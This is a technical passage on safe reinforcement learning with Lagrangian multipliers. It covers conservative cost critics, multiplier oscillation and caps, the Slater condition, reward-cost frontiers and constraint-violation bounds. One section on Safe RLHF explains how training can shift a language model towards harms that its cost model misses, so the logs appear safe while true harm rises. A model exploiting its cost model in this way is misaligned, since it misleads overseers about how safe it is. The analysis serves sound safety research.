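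Underestimating cost is more harmful than underestimating reward. A reward critic can be wrong by a constant and still rank the actions correctly, but the multiplier λ depends on how cost compares with a fixed limit. The method that Wu and colleagues analyse uses the critic's estimate for this comparison, so an estimate of 24 against a limit of 25 lowers λ even if the true cost is 30. On a button-pressing task and a hopping robot, they compared the estimates of a soft actor-critic agent's critic with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes. The estimates were far too low, and the policy exceeded the limit.

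### A conservative estimate and a local penalty

Their algorithm, conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights. It replaces the single estimate with

mean of the critics + k × their standard deviation

If four critics estimate 20, 24, 26 and 30, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 3.6, so adding k = 0.5 standard deviations to the mean gives 26.8. CAL uses this higher figure in both the policy step and the multiplier step. It uses four critics for the speed-limited robots and six for the Safety Gym tasks, with k = 0.5 for every task but one.

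The extra margin protects against errors on which the critics disagree. If they all make the same mistake, for instance because the data contain few costly events, their standard deviation is small and so is the margin. Wu and colleagues saw something like this on the button-pressing task, where the conservative estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training, which they attribute to the rarity of costs in that task.

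CAL also adds a quadratic penalty on the excess, which turns the Lagrangian into an augmented Lagrangian. In the policy step, this replaces λ with

max(0, λ + c × estimated excess)

Here c is a fixed coefficient, 10 on most tasks. At λ = 1 and c = 10, an estimated excess of 0.2 raises the effective multiplier from 1 to 3, and being 0.1 under the limit lowers it to zero. The effective multiplier therefore reacts before λ has built up or decayed. For a continuous-time version of the algorithm, Wu and colleagues prove that a large enough c makes the updates shrink steadily near a local optimum. The proof applies the constraint to the estimated cost, so the policy settles where the critics' estimate meets the limit, and the true cost there may be different.

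The two changes support each other. A steadier policy collects more data in the region where it operates, so the critics' estimates differ less there and the safety margin shrinks. In experiments on the same two tasks, the standard deviation of the critics fell towards zero and the conservative estimate approached the true cost.

Wu and colleagues tested CAL on nine simulated tasks with six seeds each. CAL trained for 100,000 to 500,000 steps, against 5 million for the on-policy baselines. Its reward was comparable to that of the best on-policy method on most tasks, although one baseline earned more on several Safety Gym tasks. None of the on-policy methods met the limit on every task. CAL also needed more computation per step of experience, usually making 20 network updates. Giving the off-policy baselines up to 20 updates per step on two tasks improved their reward but not their constraint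 satisfaction.

They also varied one component at a time on three tasks:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| k = 0 (no margin) | Many more violations; the final policy broke the limit on two of the three tasks |
| k increased up to 2 | Lower cost, but also less reward when k was too large |
| c = 0 (no quadratic penalty) | Severe oscillation, with worse reward and constraint satisfaction |
| c increased up to 1,000 | Less oscillation but slower growth in reward |
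| Two to eight critics | Generally lower cost with more critics, mainly on a harder task |

The k = 0 result suggests that damping the oscillation does not correct a biased estimate. But adding a margin to the estimated cost has the same effect on the constraint as lowering the limit by that margin, and the experiments do not include a fixed, stricter limit. They therefore do not show how much of the benefit comes from measuring the critics' disagreement and how much comes from making the limit stricter.

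A more realistic test took place on an advertising platform, where the policy bid for slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers over four weeks and could change only once a week. The aim was to maximise the advertisers' total payments while meeting each one's target return on investment. In the fourth week, CAL brought in 2.4 times the payments of the next best method. It still had a violation rate of 17.3%, though this was the lowest of the five methods, and the highest was 23.1%.

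### When the two measures drift apart periodically

Baelde studied environments that change in a regular cycle. In online advertising, for example, the same bid buys different amounts of traffic at 3 a.m. and 9 p.m. The measured cost reflects the change at once, but a critic trained on stored data lags behind or averages over the cycle. The policy step and the multiplier step then use different values of the sensitivity c, which is how much the cost changes with the policy.

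Call these values c_θ for the policy step and c_λ for the multiplier step. In the scalar model of the training loop, x and y are the distances of the policy and the multiplier from the solution. A weighted distance V = η_λ x² + η_θ y² then changes at the rate

dV/dt = −2η_θ η_λ a x² + 2η_θ η_λ (c_λ − c_θ) x y

If the two sensitivities are equal, the last term vanishes and V never grows, however strongly or quickly the environment changes. Otherwise, the last term can amplify the oscillation, most strongly when the mismatch varies at twice the loop's natural frequency.

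Suppose c_λ varies by a fraction ε_λ around its average and c_θ by a fraction ε_θ, and write h = ε_λ − ε_θ. At the worst frequency, an oscillation changes by a fraction of approximately

|h| ω₀/4 − σ

per update, where ω₀ is the natural frequency and σ is the rate at which oscillations would otherwise die out. The oscillation grows if |h| exceeds 4σ/ω₀, which is four times the damping ratio ζ. With a = c = 1, Baelde's calculations put the threshold at 1.95 when the multiplier's step size equals the policy's, at 0.61 when it is ten times as large and at 0.18 when it is a hundred times as large. Since neither sensitivity can vary by more than 100%, |h| cannot exceed 2, and below a ratio of about 1 the instability does not arise at all.

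The effective mismatch depends on the timing of the variation as well as its size. If both sensitivities vary by 40% but the critic is a quarter of a cycle late, the mismatch is 0.57, which is larger than the 0.4 for a critic that ignores the cycle.

This mechanism probably does not explain the oscillation in standard benchmarks. Safety Gym's rules do not change during training, so nothing in the environment drives a periodic mismatch. The oscillation also grows slowly. With OmniSafe's default learning rates, one policy step per multiplier update and a = c = 1, the worst period is about 970 updates, and an oscillation takes about 3,900 updates to double under a mismatch of 0.4. OmniSafe's example run has only 500 updates. The result is more relevant to systems that keep learning for weeks in a changing environment, such as the systems for managing advertising budgets that motivated it.

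Irregular errors are less dangerous because the loop tolerates more mismatch when the mismatch is spread over a wide band of frequencies. Ordinary measurement noise, which adds to the cost without changing its sensitivity, does not make oscillations grow.

### The test with a deep agent

Baelde tested the prediction on the one-step soft actor-critic agent that had shown the effect of delay, but made the cost sensitivity rise and fall in a cycle. At the predicted worst frequency, one cycle lasted about 240 steps. The critic learned from the last 5,000 steps, about 20 cycles, so it estimated an average sensitivity. The multiplier's ten-step average followed the cycle closely.

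A run counted as locked if the multiplier developed a large oscillation at half the environment's frequency, the signature of this kind of resonance. With a step-size ratio of 100 and a 40% variation in sensitivity, 29 of 50 runs across five frequencies locked, including all ten at the predicted worst frequency. At a ratio of 10, none of the ten runs with the same variation locked. With an 80% variation, runs at a ratio of 10 locked at only one of five frequencies, where nine of ten did so. At a ratio of 1, none of the 50 runs with an 80% variation locked. These results match the predicted dependence on the ratio.

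Baelde also predicted, incorrectly, that adding a term proportional to the current excess, as in PID control of the multiplier, would leave most runs locked at the worst frequency. Only 2 of 50 runs across the five frequencies locked, neither at the worst one. The linear model ignores that λ cannot fall below zero. The changing cost also moves the multiplier directly, and these swings were large enough to reach zero, which disrupted the resonance. The model is therefore a better guide to when oscillation can start than to how large oscillations behave.

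Locking reduced reward, but the constraint still held on average. The return fell from 0.248 without a cycle to 0.227 for the ordinary agent at the worst frequency. It was 0.232 with the proportional term and 0.238 for an agent whose critic was given the current point in the cycle. None of the 75 runs with that critic locked. The one-step task and plain gradient updates make this a clean test of the mechanism, but the test does not show how common the problem is in larger systems or under Adam.

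### One estimate for both updates

Baelde's main recommendation is to use the same cost estimate in both updates, most simply by using the critic's estimate to update the multiplier. This removes the mismatch whatever its size or frequency. But the multiplier then changes until the estimated cost, rather than the true cost, meets the limit. If the critic's estimate is 0.5 too low and the discounted limit is 2.5, the true cost settles at 3.

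CAL already uses a single estimate in this way, which explains why a critic that underestimates cost is so damaging there and why the method needs a safety margin. In PPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier responds to measured cost instead, so a constant error in the critic does not move the enforced limit. However, the critic's estimate and the measured cost can still disagree in ways that vary over time or between policies.

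Baelde suggests measuring the critic's bias against the raw cost and shifting the limit to correct for it. This should work if the bias changes slowly. The selection effect that Wu and colleagues describe depends on the policy, so the correction would need regular updating. However, updating it with every new measurement would bring back the original mismatch. The deep experiment does not show how well this works, because the better-informed agent kept separate estimates and still used measured cost for its multiplier.

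The critic's estimate also depends on which states it averages over. An estimate from the starting state gives little weight to late costs, as the example with 500 costly steps showed. CAL instead averages over states from its stored experience. If those states all came from the current policy, the average in the same example would be about 50, or 20 times the limit of 2.5, which is the same ratio as for the episode cost. Averaging over visited states can therefore remove most of the disagreement caused by discounting, although stored experience also contains states from older policies.

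### When a model supplies the cost

A program can count how often a simulated robot hits a hazard, but no such counter exists for harmful text. In safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (Safe RLHF), people judge a language model's responses, and a separate cost model learns to predict their judgements. Training then maximises a learned reward subject to a limit on the cost model's average score.

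If people only compare pairs of responses, the usual model of their choices depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the model's predictions unchanged, but it could change which policies satisfy a fixed limit. The developers therefore need some absolute judgements, such as "safe" and "unsafe" labels, for the limit to be meaningful.

A convergence theorem applied to this problem covers the cost model's average score and nothing else. The true cost of a policy is that score plus the cost model's average error on the responses that the policy produces:

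true cost = predicted cost + average of (true cost − predicted cost)

Training controls only the first term, and it can increase the second. A positive multiplier rewards responses that the cost model scores as harmless, whether or not they are. The same selection effect leads cost critics to underestimate costs, but a critic in a simulator can learn from the costs that follow, and PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier uses those costs directly. If the cost model supplies every cost during training, no later measurement reveals its mistakes.

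Suppose the limit allows 1% of responses to be harmful, and the cost model detects 80% of harmful responses with no false alarms. A policy with a measured rate of 1% then has a true rate of 1.25%. If training shifts the policy towards kinds of harm that the model detects only 40% of the time, the measured rate can stay at 1% while the true rate rises to 2.5%. The multiplier would not change, and the constraint would still appear satisfied in the training log.

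More rounds and larger batches would reduce the noise in the measured 1% but would not reveal the cost model's error. To measure that error, developers need new human judgements of the trained policy's responses, because the cost model learned from judgements of different responses.

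## Strict feasibility, the Slater margin and the size of the multiplier

NPG-PD's convergence theorem relies on the Slater condition, and the algorithm uses the Slater margin, ξ, to cap the multiplier. Most users of deep methods don't compute ξ, so they leave the multiplier uncapped or choose a cap another way.

### A bound on the optimal multiplier

In symbols, the Slater condition requires a policy π̄ and a number ξ > 0 such that

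J_C(π̄) ≤ d − ξ

*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) describes this as a standard assumption in primal-dual analyses, because it supports strong duality and a finite bound on λ*. Strong duality means that at λ* the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies equals the reward of the best permitted policy, π*. The bound that Ding and colleagues prove then follows in one line:

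J_R(π*) = max_π L(π, λ*) ≥ L(π̄, λ*) = J_R(π̄) − λ* (J_C(π̄) − d) ≥ J_R(π̄) + λ* ξ

The first inequality holds because π̄ is one of the policies in the maximum, and the second because its cost is at least ξ below the limit. Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π̄)) / ξ

So λ* is at most the reward that the strictly feasible policy gives up, divided by its margin. In the robot example, the detour has a cost of 10 against a limit of 25, so its margin is 15. It earns 12, which is 3 less than the best permitted policy. The bound is 3/15 = 0.2, which equals λ*. A robot that stands still has a larger margin of 25, but it gives up all 15 units of reward, so its bound is 0.6. Any strictly feasible policy gives a valid bound, but the one with the largest margin does not always give the tightest.

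J_R(π*) is unknown before training, so the theorem replaces the reward difference with its largest possible value, 1/(1−γ). This can make the bound much looser. With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 2.5, the theorem gives λ* ≤ 40, but if the strictly feasible policy earns only 5 units of reward less than π*, the original bound gives λ* ≤ 2.

### What the condition does not guarantee

The Slater condition requires only that a safe policy exist. It does not guarantee that the network can represent such a policy, that training will find one, or that training starts from one.

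Ding and colleagues call the condition "mild in practice" because designers usually know of a strictly feasible policy. Such a policy often does exist. For example, a walking robot with a speed limit can stand still. Its existence is less obvious when moving obstacles can hit a stationary robot, or when the cost function changes. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* considers costs that depend on an outside parameter. If the parameter can change the cost by at most δ per step, it can change the discounted cost by at most δ/(1−γ), and a policy with a larger margin than that stays strictly feasible for every value of the parameter. At γ = 0.99, a margin of 2.5 covers changes of less than 0.025 per step.

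The network's limitations matter because the proof requires π̄ to be among the policies over which the Lagrangian is maximised. If the network cannot represent any strictly feasible policy, this argument gives no finite bound on λ*. Strong duality can fail even when the network can represent one. Suppose a robot's policy must be deterministic, so that it always goes straight or always takes the detour. The best permitted choice earns 12, but the lowest value of the maximised Lagrangian is 15, at λ = 0.2, which leaves a duality gap of 3. Ding and colleagues cite a result that bounds this gap by a problem-dependent constant times the largest difference, in any state, between a policy's action probabilities and those of its closest match in the restricted class.

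Finding a strictly feasible policy is a separate task. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) treats the margin as unknown and gives a search algorithm called MA-OPS. It keeps an optimistic estimate of the largest margin any policy could have and a pessimistic lower bound on the margin of the policy it has selected. The search stops when that lower bound, or the margin known at the start, is at least half the optimistic estimate. The estimate has to be optimistic because an underestimate could end the search at a policy with too little margin. The main difficulty is that policies considered during the search may break the limit. MA-OPS also estimates a cost for every state and action, which is impractical for the large or continuous state spaces of deep RL.

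NPG-PD's proof starts from a uniform policy, which may exceed the limit. Ding and colleagues also analyse a simpler method that uses ordinary gradients to adjust a table of action probabilities directly. Its theorem requires a starting policy that earns at least as much reward as π*, and such a policy must exceed the limit unless it is already optimal.

### How the margin sets the cap

At γ = 0.99, NPG-PD's cap on the multiplier, 2/((1−γ)ξ), is 200 for a margin ξ of 1 and 20 for a margin of 10. A margin of 10 requires a discounted limit of at least 10, which corresponds to 100 per 1,000-step episode if cost arises evenly. Training against a stricter limit reduces the margin. If the limit falls by up to half of ξ, the cap in the proof doubles.

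If the cap is below λ*, the algorithm cannot enforce the limit. With a cap of 0.1 in the robot example, going straight scores 17.5 and the detour scores 13.5, so the robot goes straight every time at a cost of 50. Each update raises λ and the clip returns it to 0.1, so training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty that is too small.

A cap of exactly λ* is also too low, because it can make unsafe policies optimal even though the optimal value is unchanged. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under the Slater condition, restricting the multipliers to any closed, bounded, convex set that contains the optimal ones preserves the optimal value. With a cap of 0.2, a robot that always goes straight has a Lagrangian of at least 20 − 0.2 × 25 = 15 at every allowed multiplier, which is as good as the best permitted mixture. With a cap of 0.4,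 its lowest Lagrangian is 10, so it is no longer optimal. Ding and colleagues prove that if a comparison value C is at least 2λ*, and the reward gap plus C times the positive excess is at most δ, then the excess is at most 2δ/C.

A cap far above λ* does not change the solution but allows larger overshoots. Suppose λ* is 2, the multiplier follows plain gradient steps with a rate of 0.035, and episode cost starts at 50 against a limit of 25. If the policy is slow to respond, λ can reach a cap of 80 in about 92 rounds. Even if cost then drops to zero, λ takes about 90 more rounds, or 1.8 million environment steps, to fall back to 2. From a cap of 4, it would take three rounds. With Adam, the cap of 80 would probably have no effect, because steps of about 0.035 raise λ by only 61 in 1,750 rounds.

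If no policy meets the limit, λ* does not exist. Suppose the robot's limit is 5 and its only routes are the original two. Even the detour is 5 over the limit, so plain gradient steps at a rate of 0.035 raise λ by at least 0.175 per round, to at least 87.5 after 500 rounds. The robot will switch to the detour long before round 500, but by then PPO-Lagrangian's merged advantage gives reward a weight of about 1%, so small errors in the cost critic can outweigh real differences in reward.

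Problems also arise when the safest policy meets the limit exactly. With a limit of 10, the detour is permitted but has no margin, and every multiplier of at least 0.2 is optimal. No policy has a cost below the limit, so λ never falls except through measurement noise.

In a training log, an impossible limit looks the same as a cap that is too low, because in both cases λ stays at the cap and cost stays above the limit. Training a policy to minimise cost alone can help tell them apart. If this policy's cost is below the limit, the limit is achievable, and the gap is an estimate of ξ. If its cost stays above the limit, either no safe policy exists or the training method cannot find one.

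### Caps in practice

Researchers rarely derive their multiplier caps from ξ. *RECREG* lists a cap of 100, and so do Spoor and colleagues, but only for their feedback controller and not for the ordinary gradient rule. The fixed multipliers they estimated for their tasks range from 0.07 to 7.95, so a cap of 100 is more than 12 times the largest.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, used a sweep to choose a cap on the multiplier for each environment. They study a transformer that adapts to a new task from the record of its own interactions while its weights stay fixed. The multiplier changes between episodes after deployment, not during training, and a higher value makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. They tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks and set the cap to the largest value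 up to which the return stayed above 75% of its level with no multiplier. The caps were 1 for a grid world, 10 for a car robot and a two-legged runner, and 30 for a simpler wheeled robot and a four-legged walker. On the training tasks, the average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap.

The theorem's formula guarantees a cap high enough to enforce the constraint, but the cap may be so high that an overshoot greatly reduces reward. The rule of Kwon and colleagues limits the loss of reward but may set the cap too low to enforce the constraint.

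Calling the Slater condition mild therefore justifies assuming that a margin exists, but setting the cap requires knowing how large the margin is. The cap also assumes rewards between 0 and 1 per step, as in the theorem. Multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies λ* by 100, so a fixed cap of 100 can be higher than needed on one task and too low on another.

### λ* as a slope

Let v(d) be the highest reward that any policy can earn with a cost of at most d. Plotted against d, this function is the reward-cost frontier. For any policy whose cost is at most some other limit d′,

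J_R(π) = L(π, λ*) + λ* (J_C(π) − d) ≤ v(d) + λ* (d′ − d)

The frontier therefore lies on or below the line of slope λ* that touches it at d. If the frontier is smooth at d, its slope there is λ*.

The frontier is also concave, meaning its slope never increases as the limit loosens. This is because a mixture of two policies has the weighted average of their costs and rewards, so every point on the line between two achievable points is also achievable.

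If the robot can also stand still, its frontier rises from a reward of 0 at zero cost to 12 at a cost of 10, a slope of 1.2. It then rises to 20 at a cost of 50, a slope of 0.2, and stays flat after that. Every cost limit between 10 and 50 has the same optimal multiplier, 0.2. The robot switches routes abruptly as λ passes 0.2, so a sweep of fixed multipliers would find policies with costs of 50, 10 and 0 but would not reliably find one with a cost of 25, where the best policy has to randomise. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that ordinary reinforcement learning with λ fixed at λ* will solve the constrained problem.

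### A sweep of fixed multipliers

Spoor and colleagues measured frontiers for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, the simple Point robot circles inside a boundary, drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, a simulated walker or runner moves under a speed limit. For each task they trained PPO at 25 fixed multipliers, spaced logarithmically from 0.1 to 10, with ten seeds of 35 million steps at each setting. The average return and cost over the last 5% of training gave one point on the frontier.

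They then picked two limits per task and used the smoothed cost curve to find the fixed multiplier at which cost should equal each limit. They compared these fixed multipliers with the ordinary gradient rule, with a rate of 0.035, and a feedback controller, both of which adjust λ during training.

| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Cost: fixed / gradient / controller | Return: fixed / gradient / controller |
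|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 3.9 / 9.6 / 4.1 | 43.4 / 42.4 / 41.3 |
| Circle | 25 | 0.80 | 4.8 / 19.9 / 23.4 | 45.2 / 41.8 / 46.1 |
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 8.5 / 9.1 / 27.5 | 5.8 / 6.6 / 22.3 |
| Goal | 25 | 2.31 | 25.5 / 25.5 / 30.8 | 23.8 / 22.8 / 24.7 |
| Button | 10 | 7.95 | 11.4 / 7.8 / 15.6 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 3.8 |
| Button | 25 | 4.33 | 14.1 / 26.7 / 24.9 | 3.8 / 5.6 / 5.4 |
| Push | 10 | 2.24 | 11.9 / 8.9 / 10.7 | 0.9 / 0.6 / 2.0 |
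| Push | 25 | 0.73 | 28.1 / 25.4 / 20.4 | 5.0 / 4.4 / 5.5 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1.11 | 6.3 / 24.5 / 26.6 | 1,292 / 1,683 / 1,444 |
| Hopper | 400 | 0.07 | 429 / 358 / 347 | 1,980 / 1,683 / 1,713 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 1.19 | 3.0 / 22.6 / 29.8 | 2,669 / 3,128 / 3,132 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 0.53 | 410 / 382 / 418 | 4,334 / 3,400 / 4,089 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 1.70 | 4.8 / 22.3 / 16.8 | 2,862 / 2,746 / 2,965 |
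| HalfCheetah | 400 | 0.79 | 284 / 315 / 387 | 4,089 / 2,940 / 3,366 |
| Ant | 25 | 1.28 | 0.5 / 27.8 / 18.6 | −2,602 / 3,387 / 3,332 |
| Ant | 400 | 0.61 | 506 / 323 / 377 | 4,023 / 2,727 / 2,204 |

Spoor and colleagues ranked methods by return among those whose average cost met the limit, and the best method changed between tasks and between limits on the same task. On the Goal task with a limit of 25, none of the three methods qualified, with average costs of 25.48, 25.52 and 30.84. The first two are only 2% over the limit, and the fixed multiplier's excess is smaller than the standard error across seeds. The controller's excess is far too large to be due to chance.

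The gradient rule met the limit most reliably. Its average cost exceeded the limit in four of the 16 cases, by at most 11%. The fixed multiplier and the controller each exceeded it in seven, and the controller's worst average was 2.7 times the limit. At a limit of 25, the gradient rule ended with a cost between 19.9 and 27.8 on all eight tasks. The fixed multiplier's costs ranged from 0.5 to 28.1, and on five tasks they were about a quarter of the limit or less. This difference makes sense because the gradient rule keeps changing λ until the measured cost meets the limit, while a fixed multiplier cannot correct an error.

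### Testing the theory against the frontiers

The theory predicts that raising λ never increases the cost or the reward of an optimal policy. The averages measured in these runs mostly agree, but on Push and Hopper the return rose slightly over small ranges of λ. Spoor and colleagues suggest that smoothing across seeds with high variance may explain this.

Concavity is a stronger test. The Circle frontier rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then flattens, as expected. The Button frontier is close to a straight line, which is also concave. The Hopper frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, fairly flat from 25 to 300, and steep again beyond that. A true frontier cannot have this shape, because mixing policies from the two ends of the flat part would earn more than the policies in the middle.

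An exact optimiser would also never choose a policy inside such a dip, because for any fixed λ some policy at the edge would score higher. Unless measurement error explains it, the Hopper result therefore suggests that PPO failed to find the best policy at some multipliers. The gradient rule's results are consistent with this, as its average return was 1,683 at both limits although its cost rose from 24.5 to 358. With a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier had an average return of 1,980, but the standard deviation across ten seeds was 623, so the difference could be due to chance. Another possible cause of the dip is that PPO optimises discounted rewards and costs, while the frontier shows undiscounted totals.

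A small test also suggests that these curves depend on the training algorithm as well as the task. Spoor and colleagues repeated the Circle sweep using soft actor-critic, with 15 multipliers and five seeds, and obtained a different frontier with a worse trade-off. The true frontier depends only on the task, so each measured curve is best read as an estimate of what one algorithm can achieve.

### What a fixed λ means in these runs

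The runs cannot directly test whether λ* equals the slope of the frontier, because the program rescaled the cost gradient. If g_R and g_C are the gradients of reward and cost, the policy moved in the direction of

g_R − λβ g_C, where β = |g_R| / |g_C|

The effective weight on cost is λβ, which can change during training even when λ is fixed. The rescaling gives λ a similar meaning on every task, and λ = 1 weights reward and cost equally. Ten of the 16 fixed multipliers in the table lie between 0.5 and 2, although returns on the speed tasks are often hundreds of times larger than on the navigation tasks.

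As a result, λ no longer measures reward per unit of cost. On the Goal task, the multiplier was 4.67 at a limit of 10 and 2.31 at a limit of 25. If these were slopes of a concave frontier, loosening the limit from 10 to 25 would add between 35 and 70 to the return, but the fixed runs gained only 18. On Walker2d, the same calculation gives a gain of 199 to 446, but the fixed runs gained 1,665.

When the gradients are exact, the policy stops moving only if the formula's two terms cancel, which requires them to have the same length. The second term is always λ times as long as the first, so they can cancel only if λ is 1 or the reward gradient is zero. Any other value of λ would push the policy along the frontier, towards more reward if λ is below 1 and towards less cost if it is above. In practice, sampling noise keeps both gradient lengths well above zero, which probably explains why cost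 changed gradually with λ on many tasks. Even so, the rescaling may make cost drop more sharply near λ = 1 than it would with a fixed λ and no rescaling.

This may explain the largest miss among the navigation tasks. On Circle, a fixed multiplier of 0.8 should have produced a cost of 25 but produced 4.75. Cost may fall abruptly somewhere below 0.8, either because the best policy at that limit has to randomise or because of the rescaling. Smoothing would then turn the drop into a gradual slope, and the multiplier read off at a cost of 25 would be wrong. Spoor and colleagues attribute a mismatch of this kind to smoothing. A finer sweep around 0.8, with each seed's cost shown separately, would reveal whether cost drops abruptly. The miss had little effect on reward, since the fixed multiplier's return was 45.2, compared with 46.1 for the controller at a cost of 23.4.

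Smoothing may also have affected Hopper's multiplier at a limit of 400, because its value of 0.07 is below the smallest value in the sweep. The spread across seeds is a problem for several other entries. Ant's average return of −2,602 at a fixed multiplier has a standard deviation of 6,697, compared with 23 for the gradient rule at the same limit. Individual runs can also break the limit even when their average meets it.

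Because the ranking of methods depends on the limit, Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at limits from both steep and flat parts of its frontier. They suggest 15 and 40 for Goal, 20 and 150 for Circle, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper. The usual single limit of 25 falls in a different part of the frontier on each task, so an average over tasks at that limit mixes tasks where safety requires giving up a lot of reward with tasks where it requires giving up very little.

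## Constraint violations during training

Policies trained with the gradient rule that Spoor and colleagues tested ended near their cost limit on most tasks, but a final average doesn't include violations from earlier in training. The update rule itself causes some violations, because a multiplier that starts too low can rise only while the policy exceeds its limit.

### The accounting identity

In every round, the plain gradient rule adds η_λ times the measured excess to λ. As long as λ stays above zero and below any cap, these changes add up over T rounds to

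λ_T − λ_0 = η_λ Σ (J_C(π_t) − d)

The summed excess therefore equals the rise in λ divided by η_λ, however well the policy learns. For a given rise in λ, a better policy optimiser can change the timing of the violations but not their net total.

Suppose a task needs λ = 1 and training starts from λ = 0. At the libraries' default rate of 0.035, λ reaches 1 once the excess cost per episode, summed over rounds, is about 29. At 0.00048, the theorem's rate for 1,750 rounds at γ = 0.99, the sum must reach about 2,100. If the policy is 35 over its limit in every round, this takes one round at the default rate and sixty at the theorem's. With 20 episodes per round, the agent incurs 700 units of cost above the limit at the default rate and 42,000 at the theorem's. The theorem's rate would take even longer in practice, because its step multiplies the discounted excess. If that is a tenth of the episode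 excess, as when cost accrues evenly over the episode, the sixty rounds become about six hundred.

Starting λ higher reduces the necessary violation. If λ starts at its final value, the summed excess is zero, and if it starts at 2 and ends at 1, at the default rate the policy must undershoot the cost limit by a total of 29 units. But the designer would have to guess the right value before training.

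In the scalar loop, the identity also gives the summed excess until the cost first returns to the limit, which is the first peak of λ divided by η_λ. For a policy rate of 0.0003, λ peaks at 11 λ* when the step-size ratio is 117, and the summed excess is about 310 λ*. At a ratio of 1, the multiplier is slower and peaks at only 1.3 λ*, but the summed excess is about 4,300 λ*, roughly 14 times as much.

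The identity does not hold under Adam, because λ takes about 29 rounds to reach 1 under a constant excess of any size. The summed excess by then is about 1,000 if the policy is 35 over the limit and about 71 if it is 2.5 over. With plain steps, λ would reach 1 at a summed excess of about 29 in both cases. Adam's running mean can also keep λ rising for a few rounds after the cost has fallen below the limit. A sustained rise in λ still requires sustained violation, but the total violation can no longer be inferred from the final value of λ.

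### From the identity to the theorem's bound

The violation bound for NPG-PD has the same source. Clipping λ at zero can only make it larger than the identity predicts. If λ starts at zero and never reaches its cap, then

average excess ≤ λ_T / (η_λ T)

Substituting the theorem's step size, 2(1−γ)/√T, and the largest value it allows for λ, 2/((1−γ)ξ), turns the right-hand side into

1 / ((1−γ)² ξ √T)

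This is half of the 2/ξ term in the bound that Ding and colleagues prove. They need the longer regret argument because λ can reach its cap, where it stops rising even if the policy keeps exceeding the limit.

For 1,750 rounds at γ = 0.99 and a Slater margin of 2.5, this bound is about 96 in discounted cost, close to the largest possible excess of 97.5. The final value of λ gives a much tighter bound. If λ ended at 2, the average excess was at most 2.4. That is still almost as large as the discounted limit of 2.5, so with the theorem's step size, the policy could average nearly twice its permitted cost over the whole run.

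If λ is updated by plain gradient steps on episode cost, with the default learning rate of 0.035, and ends at 2 after 1,750 rounds, then cost exceeds the limit by an average of at most about 0.03 per episode. The default rate does very well by this measure, but rounds in which the policy was safer than necessary offset violations in the average.

### Signed and strong violation

Suppose the cost alternates between 0 and 50 against a limit of 25, so every second policy exceeds the limit by 25. With plain steps of size 0.035, λ rises by 0.875 after each unsafe policy and falls by 0.875 after each safe one. Over 500 rounds, the signed violation, in which safe policies offset unsafe ones, is zero, but the strong violation, which adds up only the amounts above the limit, is 6,250.

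Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, use the same kind of example to criticise earlier guarantees for primal-dual methods. They attribute the offsetting to oscillation in the algorithms themselves, so a sharper analysis would not remove it.

A bound on strong violation, unlike a bound on signed violation, limits how often a policy can be unsafe. If the total strong violation over K episodes is at most V, no more than V/ε episodes can use a policy that exceeds the constraint limit by ε or more. When V grows more slowly than K, the share of such episodes shrinks towards zero.

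Strong violation is still measured by expected cost, so the best permitted policy in the robot example has zero strong violation even though it sometimes drives through the hazards.

### Algorithms with bounds on strong violation

Efroni and co-authors asked in 2020 whether Lagrangian methods could keep strong violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes, K. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave a partial answer with the OptAug-CMDP algorithm, which learns a model of an unknown CMDP with finitely many states and actions and fixed-length episodes. Its strong violation and the sum of its positive reward gaps both grow as √K.

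The algorithm requires a known policy that satisfies the constraint by some margin, and a lower bound on that margin. It first runs this policy repeatedly to collect data. For a problem with five states, five actions, five steps per episode and a margin of 1, the formula for the length of this phase gives about 310,000 episodes, without constants and logarithmic factors, if half the margin must remain in the learned model. The agent does not violate the constraint during this phase, but it learns only from safe behaviour.

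In the second phase, each round nearly minimises an augmented Lagrangian, whose quadratic penalty discourages the policy from exceeding its limit. The proof then applies the accounting identity to single rounds. Under the learned model, the excess in round k is at most

(λ_{k+1} − λ_k) / η_k

The step size η_k grows as k^2.5, while the bound on λ grows only in proportion to k. The constraint violation due to imperfect optimisation therefore shrinks at least as fast as k^−1.5, and its sum stays bounded. The √K growth in total violation comes from errors in the learned model. Such a fast-growing step size for the multiplier would be disastrous in PPO-Lagrangian, but here the quadratic penalty restrains the policy before λ changes. The method can require a lot of computation, because the number of ordinary planning problems it solves in each round can grow as k⁵.

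The 2024 algorithm of Müller and colleagues needs no known safe policy and makes only one policy update per episode. Like RPG-PD, it adds an entropy bonus and a penalty on large multipliers. It also gives optimistic estimates to actions it has rarely tried. Its strong violation grows as K^0.93, only slightly slower than K, so halving the average violation takes about 16,000 times as many episodes. The paper states that the algorithm requires no prior knowledge of the CMDP, but the step size and multiplier cap in its main theorem depend on the Slater margin.

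They compared this algorithm with an ordinary primal-dual method on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The ordinary method kept violating the constraint, while the regularised one settled. Changing the ordinary method's learning rate altered the frequency of its oscillations but not their size, which only regularisation reduced. This agrees with the game in which only the average converges. The ordinary method did better when measured by signed violation. The plots used settings tuned by experiment, because the theorem's settings needed many episodes to show a benefit.

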